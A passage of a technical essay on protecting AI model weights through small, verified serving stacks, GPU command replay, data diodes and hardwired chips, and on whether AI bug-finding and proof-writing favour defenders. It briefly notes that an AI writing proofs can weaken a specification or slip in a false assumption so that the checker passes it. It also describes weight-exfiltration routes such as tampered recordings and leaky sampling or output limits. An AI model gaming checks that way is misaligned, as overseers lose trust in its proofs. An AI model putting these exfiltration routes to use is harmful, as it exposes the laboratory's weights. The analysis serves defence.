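Park and Lin tested the replayer on Mali GPUs and Broadcom's v3d with 33 neural networks. Start-up was up to a hundred times faster than with the normal stack. Running a network took between 68 per cent less time and 15 per cent more. The replayer gives the GPU one job at a time, which alone added an average of 4 per cent to the running time in a test of six networks.

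A recording contains a fixed sequence of jobs, so the input can't change which jobs run. A single job can still branch, because the recorder copies all its code, including branches that didn't run during recording. By default the GPU model and its firmware version must match the recording exactly, though small patches can adapt a recording to a related GPU.

*Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021), a companion paper that builds on GPUReplay, deals with where to make the recordings. Park and Lin wanted to run neural networks inside TrustZone, Arm's trusted execution environment for phones, but phones use around 80 GPU models and few developers own them all. They therefore ran the driver on a cloud server without a GPU and sent its register accesses to the phone's own GPU. Without optimization, recording even a tiny neural network for reading handwritten digits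 needed about 2,800 accesses and took 117 seconds over a mobile connection. By grouping accesses and predicting their results, they cut recording to between 10 and 40 seconds for the neural networks they tested.

AI laboratories buy thousands of identical GPUs, so they don't have the problem of too many GPU models. Recording is useful to them because it doesn't require the real weights. A laboratory could run CUDA and the rest of NVIDIA's stack on a machine with random numbers in place of the weights, then copy the recording to servers that hold the real model. An attacker who took over the recording machine would not find the weights there.

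The attacker could still tamper with the recording, for example by adding a command that copies weights to the output address. GPUReplay's replayer checks recordings before it runs them. To protect weights, that check would have to cover what each GPU routine can read and write, as Honeycomb's validator does. Without such a check, the whole stack on the recording machine would remain in the trusted code base.

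### What stands in the way on data-centre GPUs

Park and Lin designed GPUReplay for GPUs that share a chip and memory with the main processor and that a driver controls directly through registers. An NVIDIA data-centre GPU has its own memory, and its driver does much of its work by sending messages to the GSP firmware. A recorder could log these messages too. But when confidential computing is on, the driver and the GPU agree new encryption keys for each session, so messages recorded in one session would be meaningless in the next. The replayer would have to agree keys and encrypt each message itself, which would make it larger.

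The work of serving a language model also varies more than that of recognising an image, because requests differ in length and new ones arrive while others are in progress. Engines such as vLLM handle part of this variation by recording the GPU's work for a set of batch sizes and padding each batch up to the next recorded size. They replay these recordings through NVIDIA's driver, so the driver stays in the trusted code base, but their approach shows that a few dozen recordings may be enough. Differences in length are not a major obstacle, because a GPU routine can read each request's length from memory and branch on it.

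Using many GPUs is harder. A frontier model needs dozens of H100s working together, each waiting for results from the others. Park and Lin avoided running jobs at the same time because the number of possible orders of events grows exponentially, making faithful replay correspondingly harder. One could replay each GPU's work separately and let the GPUs signal to each other through memory, without exposing the order of events to the processors running the replayers. That seems feasible, but it would require new research rather than a port of existing code.

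### A smaller driver and fewer routines

An operator could also write a small driver instead of replaying a large one. tinygrad, a neural-network library from George Hotz's company tiny corp, had fewer than 20,000 lines at the end of 2025, excluding tests and generated files. Its own drivers can run some AMD and NVIDIA cards without the manufacturer's kernel driver. NVIDIA's kernel driver has more than a million lines, partly because it supports many GPUs, displays and ways of sharing a card that a server dedicated to one model doesn't use.

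tinygrad's size understates what an operator would have to trust. The library runs on Python, whose interpreter has hundreds of thousands of lines, and its drivers load the same closed firmware as the manufacturers' own. An operator could leave Python off the server by using tinygrad only to generate commands in advance and replaying them with a small program.

The routines that run on the GPU also need trimming. In 2025 researchers at Stanford combined every step of running a one-billion-parameter Llama model into a single GPU routine, and later did the same for a 70-billion-parameter model spread across eight GPUs. They did this for speed, since a GPU sits idle between routines. Both versions outperformed existing serving engines.

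Combining routines could also improve security. A host that can only start the whole calculation cannot stop after one matrix multiplication and request the result, so this would block composition attacks that reveal weights one column at a time. But each combined routine works for only one model on one type of GPU, and its code is harder to follow than a series of simple routines.

### Proving that the routines are correct

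A fixed list of routines is a much better target for proof than PyTorch. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, points out that inference has an unusually clean specification for such a large system, because the next token's probabilities are a mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens. Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL recently started Keystone, a project to build verified software for serving language models, with AI writing much of the proof. The British research agency ARIA funds it.

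Keystone's hardest task is to prove that fast code computes the same function as the simple definition. Fast engines store intermediate results in scattered blocks of memory, reuse work when two prompts begin the same way, and let new requests join a running batch. A bug in any of these could mix up two users' data.

To protect weights, the specification has to tightly limit what it leaves open. A model usually picks its next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes. If the specification allowed any likely token, a program could meet it and still leak the weights through its choices, as a kernel with a loose specification can. Deriving the random numbers from a seed that the program can't influence would close this channel. Rounding causes a similar but smaller problem, because a GPU that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total.

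An operator who compiles the routines in advance still relies on the compiler. Donaldson's group tested GPU compilers by choosing a random path through a program's branches, generating a program that would follow that path if compiled correctly, and checking that it did. They found many previously unknown bugs in several vendors' compilers. CompCert shows that a compiler can be largely proved correct. Of its original 42,000 lines, about 6,000 were the compiler and 32,000 were the proof. But CompCert compiles C for ordinary processors, not GPUs.

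Another way to avoid trusting a compiler is to prove properties of its output. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. For GPU routines, the most useful property would be that a routine writes only to permitted addresses and leaves no weights in memory the host can read. This is a weaker requirement than producing the right answer, and probably much easier to prove.

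*TorchLean*, from February 2026, lets developers describe a neural network in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, much as they would in PyTorch. It also defines exactly how 32-bit numbers round, so developers have a precise definition of the network to compare fast code with. A proof about a network in TorchLean doesn't cover the NVIDIA driver or firmware that would run the network on a server.

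### RAND's purpose-built inference site

In RAND's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe designing an entire AI data centre to withstand attack by a state. They used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses to prevent before considering specific threats and controls. They listed the steps a generic data centre performs, aggressively cut the unnecessary ones, and repeated the exercise. This led to five decisions, each of which removes the need for some software.

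| Comer and Young's decision | Software an operator could then leave out |
|---|---|
| Users accept delays and interruptions | Automatic failover and live repair |
| Fixed software and no networking | Package managers, remote administration and most network code |
| Custom, special-purpose design | Drivers and options for other uses |
| Restricted physical inputs | Support for removable drives and spare devices |
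| Minimal staff on site | Most local log-ins and maintenance tools |

The right-hand column is an inference from their decisions. Comer and Young themselves conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited upside.

RAND's August 2026 report on secure inference data centres recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its design divides each site into partitions that communicate through formally verified protocols, with data diodes to make links one-way. A data diode is usually an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software flaw can make data flow backwards.

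Diodes also simplify the software around them. The receiver can't request a lost packet again, so the two ends can't use the internet's normal protocols and need something much simpler, such as sending every packet twice. But an inference site has to let answers out, and a diode can't distinguish an answer from disguised weights, so the site still needs an output guard and a bandwidth cap.

RAND is also funding an attempt to formally verify the kind of code that would protect links between machines. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to use AI to help verify the roughly 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up an encrypted WireGuard connection. The project is meant to produce either a proof or a clear account of what prevented one.

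### Moving trust into the hardware

In its 2024 study, RAND proposed developing hardware that holds weights and lets the host use them only for inference, much as a hardware security module lets a host use keys without reading them. The device would accept and return token numbers, and would have no command for reading the weights. The host's operating system, driver and libraries would then be outside the trusted code base. Ascend-CC comes close to this on a single Huawei chip, but its firmware includes a small version of Linux.

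*VECODI* shows how much the size of a trusted code base depends on what counts as trusted. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) designed it for microcontrollers, the very small computers in sensors and appliances. Arm's TrustZone divides such a chip into a Secure World, which holds keys and start-up code, and a Normal World for everything else. Earlier systems put the code that runs the neural network into the Secure World, where a flaw in it could expose the keys.

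VECODI creates a third area in Normal World memory, and the Secure World prevents other Normal World programs from reading or changing that area while the network runs. Code in this area cannot access the Secure World's keys. The design puts 96 per cent less trusted code in the Secure World than earlier designs did, and adds a delay of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent. VECODI also limits how many questions each customer can ask, which makes it harder to reconstruct the model from its answers.

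That 96 per cent doesn't apply to the weights. The code in the third area reads the model in plaintext, and Kiri and colleagues assume that the model's owner has written it correctly. An exploitable flaw in it could expose the model, though not the keys. For the purpose of preventing weight theft, the inference code is therefore still in the trusted code base, and only making it smaller or proving it correct would help.

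Building the weights into the chip can shrink the serving stack much further. In February 2026 the Canadian company Taalas announced a chip that permanently contains Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Taalas says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Most of the weights are stored as a pattern in the silicon, so the server needs no program to load or decrypt them. A small amount of ordinary memory holds the conversation and any later adjustments to the model.

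Software can't copy weights out of a chip that has no circuit for reading them out, however many zero-days an attacker has. But the chip's design files contain the weights, and they have to pass through chip-design programs, which are very large and mostly closed-source, and then go to the factory. A state could try to steal them at either stage. Each finished chip is also a copy of the weights that can't be erased, and a thief with the right laboratory might be able to read them under a microscope. At eight billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips, all of which would have to be guarded.

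The other problem is the time it takes to change models. Taalas says it can adapt its design to a new model in about two months by changing two layers of the chip. This could suit a government that plans to use one model for years, but a laboratory that updates its main model every few weeks would always be running an old version.

### A line budget

The next table estimates how much code a GPU server would need if it only had to run one finished model. It also gives a figure for a machine that trains a model. The server receives and returns only token numbers, and other machines handle text, user accounts and uploaded files. The kernel figure is a count of existing code. The others are rough estimates, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

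| Part | Serving | Training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 12,000 | 12,000 | seL4, upper count |
| Start-up, attestation and decryption | 8,000 | 8,000 | Estimate |
| Input and output | 2,000 | 2,000 | Estimate. LionsOS has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines |
| Control of the model: batches, memory, choice of tokens or data | 3,000 | 5,000 | Estimate. llama2.c has about 700 lines in all |
| GPU routines | 10,000 | 20,000 | Estimate. llm.c's GPU version has about 5,000 lines in all, but uses NVIDIA's libraries |
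| GPU driver or replayer | 20,000 | 20,000 | Estimate. GPUReplay's replayer has a few thousand lines, for simpler GPUs |
| Links between GPUs and machines | 5,000 | 50,000 | Estimate |
| Checkpoints and recovery from failures | — | 15,000 | Estimate |
| **Total, without firmware** | **60,000** | **132,000** | |

SGLang, PyTorch's core and NVIDIA's kernel driver together have about 2.4 million lines of code, so a minimal server of 60,000 lines would be a fortyfold reduction, even before counting Linux and the closed libraries. At one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines, the minimal server would have a 55 per cent chance of containing none. seL4's proofs would raise this to about 61 per cent. If memory-safe languages and a validator for GPU routines removed 70 per cent of the remaining flaws, the chance would reach 86 per cent. If the flaw density were ten times higher, the server with all these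 protections would have only a 22 per cent chance of containing no exploitable flaw, so the operator would still want independent layers of defence around it.

A server this simple would also suit seL4, whose verified versions run on only one processor core. The server would mostly replay recorded commands and pass along token numbers, which takes very little processor time, so one core might be enough.

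The budget leaves out firmware, which nobody outside the vendor can shrink. NVIDIA's GSP firmware came to 62 MB for several generations of GPU. If half of that applied to one GPU, and each line of code compiled to about 15 bytes, as in GPUReplay's replayer, the firmware would have about two million lines. This estimate is very crude, since the files may contain a lot besides code. But even if it were 30 times too high, the firmware would be at least as large as everything else on the server combined.

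Replaying fixed commands would make that firmware harder to attack without making it smaller. The GSP would receive the same kinds of message in the same order every day, and an outsider's prompt would change only the numbers in GPU memory, which the GSP doesn't interpret. An attacker would need to take over the host's 60,000 lines of code before sending the firmware anything unusual. Fixed commands wouldn't help if someone had tampered with the firmware before delivery, and the network cards and management controller have their own firmware.

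### The parts of training that resist freezing

Training repeats the same arithmetic nearly as much as serving does. GPUReplay can record one training step and replay it repeatedly, with an ordinary program checking after each step whether to stop. The work around that step is much harder to specify in advance.

Suppose 200 researchers each change 100 lines a day of code that handles the weights. If each reviewer can check 500 lines a day, the laboratory would need 40 expert reviewers just to keep up. Proving the code correct by traditional methods would be even slower. Donaldson recalls that adding one feature to seL4, a kernel with under 10,000 lines at the time, took around a person-year of new proof work. Moving experiments to small models outside the protected area would greatly reduce the amount of code to check.

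The simplest way to handle a broken machine is to stop the whole run and restart from the last checkpoint. This takes little software but can be expensive. If a large run failed once an hour and each restart took ten minutes, it would lose about 17 per cent of its computing time, or roughly $170 million on a run costing $1 billion. Software that replaces a failed machine while the others carry on avoids most of this loss, but it has to react to events that no recording could contain.

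Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, makes training harder to isolate. The model has to produce answers during training, so the site also needs a serving stack and a fast way to send updated weights from the training machines to the serving machines, perhaps every few minutes. Many tasks involve running programs the model has written or letting it use a browser. Those programs can run on separate machines that receive only the model's output, but their results return to the training run as new input, and researchers keep adding new kinds of task.

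Engineers may also want to inspect individual weights when a training run goes wrong, and researchers who study a model's internals need to do so routinely. A server that accepts only token numbers doesn't allow this, so the laboratory would have to provide a separate, closely guarded set of tools with direct access to the weights. Those tools would also be part of the trusted code base.

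## Whether AI bug-finding and AI proof-writing favour the defender

AI models can now find software flaws that experts missed for decades, and they can write proofs that rule flaws out. If defenders used them to fix every exploitable flaw in Linux and NVIDIA's driver, an operator would have much less reason to shrink either. But attackers can search the same code with similar models, so whether defenders come out ahead depends on how many flaws there are and how fast defenders can remove them.

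### Whether patching drains a stockpile

Fixing a flaw sets a state back only if the state holds an exploit for it. Suppose a program has 1,000 usable flaws and the state has exploits for 50 of them. If the vendor finds and fixes 100 at random, the state loses about five exploits. If the program had only 100 flaws, the same work would eliminate the state's whole stockpile. The rediscovery rate, which is how often someone else independently finds a flaw that the state already knows, shows whether patching is shrinking the stockpile.

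*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 study for RAND, describes a private collection of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They belonged to a research group that RAND used as a stand-in for a state. The flaws behind them stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A quarter stayed unknown for less than about 18 months, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws.

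Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reported higher rates than RAND in *Taking Stock*. Of the more than 2,600 flaws they examined, 12.7 per cent had reports from at least two separate parties, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. They attribute much of the difference to data and method. RAND compared a secret collection with public knowledge, whereas Herr and colleagues compared reports from people who all wanted to tell the vendor and often used similar tools. RAND's figure is probably the better guide to a stockpile, though it comes from a single group and predates AI bug-finding.

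If a state has 50 exploits and loses a fraction r of them each year, it has 50(1 − r)^t left after t years.

| Yearly loss (r) | Basis | Left after five years | New exploits needed each year to keep 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's yearly rediscovery rate | 37 | 3 |
| 13.5% | RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 24 | 7 |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues' rate for Android | 15 | 11 |
| 50% | Illustration of much faster rediscovery | 2 | 25 |

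The first two rows both come from RAND's data, but they differ because the 5.7 per cent is a median over yearly intervals and the average life comes from a curve fitted to all the lifetimes.

A state that keeps finding g exploits a year never runs out, because its stockpile settles at g/r. At ten a year, that would be about 175 exploits for the lowest r in the table and 20 for the highest. AI should raise r, since more people will find the same flaws, but it also raises g. If it doubled both, the stockpile would stay the same size.

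The state would still have to pay for more replacements. Another RAND report estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost $125 million to $375 million, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. Much of the uncertainty comes from how long flaws last. A leading state could afford to pay several times these amounts.

People disagreed about the value of patching long before AI. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, doubted that finding and patching flaws did much good in the long run, and cited an argument that testing large systems soon has diminishing returns. But *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that in Chromium and Firefox it made flaws harder for attackers to find. Browsers are a favourable case because their makers have paid outsiders to search them for years, and nobody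 has searched GPU drivers as hard.

### What AI bug-finding achieved in 2026

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. The model was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them, succeeding twice in several hundred attempts to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits.

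A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. The conditions were easier than in a real attack. Mozilla had already patched the flaws, and the test program imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages but lacked the browser's sandbox and other defences. The experiment therefore tested only one step in an exploit chain. In separate work, though, the model wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser and operating-system sandboxes.

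In another test, Carlini and colleagues ran their models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 fully patched open-source projects. They graded the worst crash the models could cause at each entry point on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten targets, meaning it gained full control over what the program did next.

The searches were cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary network connections, though it wouldn't have exposed any data. A similar search of the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found a flaw that automated testing and human reviewers had missed for 16 years.

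Keeping code closed gives less protection than it used to. Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, look for flaws in that code, and check them against the original program. It has found firmware flaws this way that give an attacker full control of smartphones. A state could try the same on NVIDIA's CUDA libraries and GPU firmware. An operator could search them too, but would then have to wait for NVIDIA to fix any flaws it found.

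There is little public evidence about how AI-found flaws affect the GPU stack. Anthropic (2026) lists catalogued flaws that its models have found in open-source software, including Linux, the Firecracker virtual machine monitor, and runc, a program that starts containers on many servers. The runc flaw let a malicious container image write to the host's files. The list has no entries for NVIDIA, CUDA or PyTorch, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. Flaws appear on the list only after a disclosure period, and a search of open-source projects would not cover CUDA's closed libraries.

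A single automated search by OpenAI found 948 flaws in Linux, which has about 32.4 million lines of code. That is roughly one flaw per 34,000 lines, so the illustrative figure of one per 100,000 used so far may be too low for Linux, although many of the 948 are probably in code that a GPU server never runs.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on a programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In a month they found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The older model had evidently missed many of the flaws in Firefox.

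Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. The May figures for reports and patches come from a notice by Openwall (2026), which runs security mailing lists, and the November figures come from Anthropic.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

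The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched tripled. In May, Anthropic gave several reasons for the lag. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

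The security company VulnCheck is more critical, counting only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 also includes fixes that maintainers did not report to Anthropic. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

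VulnCheck's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. Outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, examined 34 reports and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck had seen attackers exploit only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could mean most of the flaws aren't useful to attackers, but states' zero-day attacks are the least likely to be discovered.

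The same ledger may be evidence that flaws are now rediscovered faster. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670, about 23 per cent of the ledger. If each were an independent discovery, the rediscovery rate would be much higher than RAND's 5.7 per cent a year. But such a sudden jump could partly reflect changes in record-keeping, and some duplicates may be two runs of Claude finding the same flaw. In at least one clear case of independent discovery, the security company AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it, according to VulnCheck.

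Users then have to install each patch. The rating agency Moody's found a median delay of 87 days for flaws that attackers were already exploiting and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar backlog in data on 1,293 companies. An AI laboratory could install patches much sooner, but only after the vendor has written them.

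Companies fix flaws faster in their own code than in code maintained by volunteers. Anthropic says customers used its code-scanning product to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they owned the code and could patch it themselves. A laboratory that had written its own 60,000-line serving stack would have the same advantage and could fix a flaw the day it found one.

### What attackers are doing with the same tools

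In November 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group reported that state-backed groups and criminals were adopting AI for more of their operations. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) mentions systems in which several AI agents work together on an intrusion. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such framework exploited flaws without human input. Those flaws already had patches, so this is evidence of faster attacks on organisations that patch slowly, not of attackers using zero-days found by AI.

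A patch can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for more than half of the 40 Linux flaws it tried, given only each flaw's catalogue number and a link to the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can piece together a working exploit from public clues. This makes it harder for open-source projects, which discuss and store changes in public, to keep a flaw secret until users have the fix.

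Defenders have a head start. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind the best models in cyber skills. But if a vendor takes the usual 90 days to release a fix and a typical user takes another 107 to install it, the flaw stays open for about six and a half months, which uses up nearly all the head start. A state with its own strong models would catch up sooner.

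### Why small, frozen code is easier to exhaust

Even if AI removed every flaw from the existing code, new code would bring more. Linux grew by about 563,000 lines in its latest release cycle. At one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines, that adds five or six flaws per release, and a release appears every nine or ten weeks. If it takes six months to find each new flaw, fix it and install the fix, about 15 will be present at any time.

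Developers could reduce that number by searching code for flaws before they release it. Catching nine-tenths of new flaws would reduce it from 15 to 1.5. Carlini and colleagues expect pre-release searching to be one of the main benefits of AI for defenders.

A small serving stack that rarely changes would gain few new flaws, and the laboratory could afford to search it thoroughly. The OpenBSD runs cost about $20 each. A 60,000-line stack might have 120 files, and 100 runs on each would cost about $240,000. The laboratory would have to repeat the search with each new model, because attackers' models will keep improving after the code is frozen. It could at least use its own strongest model before anyone outside had one as good.

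### What AI can already prove

AI bug-finding helps both sides, but AI proof-writing mostly helps the defender, because an attacker gains little from a proof that a kernel has no flaw of a certain kind. The defender doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a separate program checks every step. A proof that passes is as good as any other, however many times the AI failed first, whereas each false bug report wastes a maintainer's time.

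*VeruSAGE* (2025) tested AI agents on 849 proof tasks from eight pieces of systems software that people had already verified with Verus. The best agent completed over 80 per cent of them, and over 90 per cent of another set of proofs that human experts had not yet finished. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models only a formal specification and asked for both the program and its proof. The models succeeded on 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks. Both tests used models that are now about a year old, so current ones should do better. But the tasks were small, and each came with a specification.

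Work on real software has started, with Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, Galois' WireGuard project and Keystone. None of these covers a complete kernel or a GPU driver.

### What proving 10,000 to a million lines might cost

The seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, which would cost about $320 a line at $250,000 per person-year. The next table shows the cost of human experts if effort grows in proportion to code size, and if it grows with the square of code size, as research on earlier proofs suggests.

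The AI estimates are much rougher. The low one assumes three lines of proof per line of code, as in the Atmosphere microkernel, and 31 cents per line, the price of translating Bun to Rust. The high one assumes 25 lines of proof per line of code, as in seL4, and ten times the price per line, because a hard proof may need many failed attempts. Both assume that cost rises in proportion to code size.

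| Lines of code | Human experts, proportional | Human experts, squared | AI, low | AI, high | Time for one person to read the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3.2 million | $3.8 million | $9,000 | $780,000 | 11 working days |
| 100,000 | $32 million | $380 million | $93,000 | $7.8 million | 113 working days |
| 1,000,000 | $320 million | $38 billion | $930,000 | $78 million | About 5 years |

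A laboratory could easily afford to prove 10,000 lines at any of these prices. For a 60,000-line serving stack, the AI estimates run from $56,000 to $4.7 million, so a proof could still be affordable even if they were ten times too low. The cost of proving a million lines is far less certain. The high estimate is $78 million, but it would be $7.8 billion if AI costs also rose with the square of code size.

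The last column assumes that the specification is a little over half as long as the code, as it was for seL4, and that a person can carefully read 500 lines a day. AI doesn't remove the need for this reading, because people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want.

### Why specifications still need people

Suppose an operator wants an output guard that lets through at most 20 kilobytes a second. If the specification defines the limit as a monthly average, a guard could send 52 gigabytes at once, stay silent for the rest of the month, and still meet it. Applying the limit to each second would prevent this. An AI could prove a guard correct against either version, but someone has to know that the limit exists to stop a thief from removing the weights quickly in order to choose the right one.

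An AI can also make a proof easier by weakening the specification or adding a false assumption, and the checker will accept the result. So people have to read every assumption and the statement the AI claims to have proved. Fonseca and colleagues found that human experts get specifications wrong too.

AI can still help with this work by writing deliberately faulty guards, such as one that sends a month's data at once, and checking that the specification rejects each of them. But this tests only for faults that a person or the AI has thought of.

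### Two forecasts, and how to tell between them

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, after a difficult transition. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool.

A more pessimistic forecast is that large codebases will stay exploitable throughout that transition. The growing backlog of unpatched flaws and the tenfold jump in Firefox findings with a better model both support this forecast. Both forecasts could be right. For model weights, the length of the transition matters most, because a laboratory that becomes secure in five years can't recover weights stolen next year.

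The overlap between independent searches would show roughly how many flaws remain in a codebase. If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m of them are found by both, the total is roughly n₁n₂/m. For example, if two teams find 80 and 50 flaws in a GPU driver and 40 are the same, the driver has about 100 flaws, and the teams have found 90 of them. If only four are the same, it has about 1,000, and nearly 900 are still unknown. The method tends to underestimate the total, because both teams find the easy flaws first.

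Researchers could also run each new model on old code that nobody has changed except to fix flaws. If a much stronger model found almost nothing new, the remaining flaws would probably be few or very hard to find. RAND's study is also worth repeating. If the average life of an exploit fell from 6.9 years to a few months, that would be direct evidence that defenders are fixing the flaws that stockpiled exploits rely on. Repeating the study would require another private collection of exploits, which owners rarely share.

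For proofs, the most useful measurement would be the total money and human hours needed to verify one real GPU driver, including the hours spent writing its specification and modelling the hardware. Attackers with strong models should then get several months to try to break the driver. If they found flaws only in the unproved firmware below it, an operator would know to spend money on securing that firmware next.
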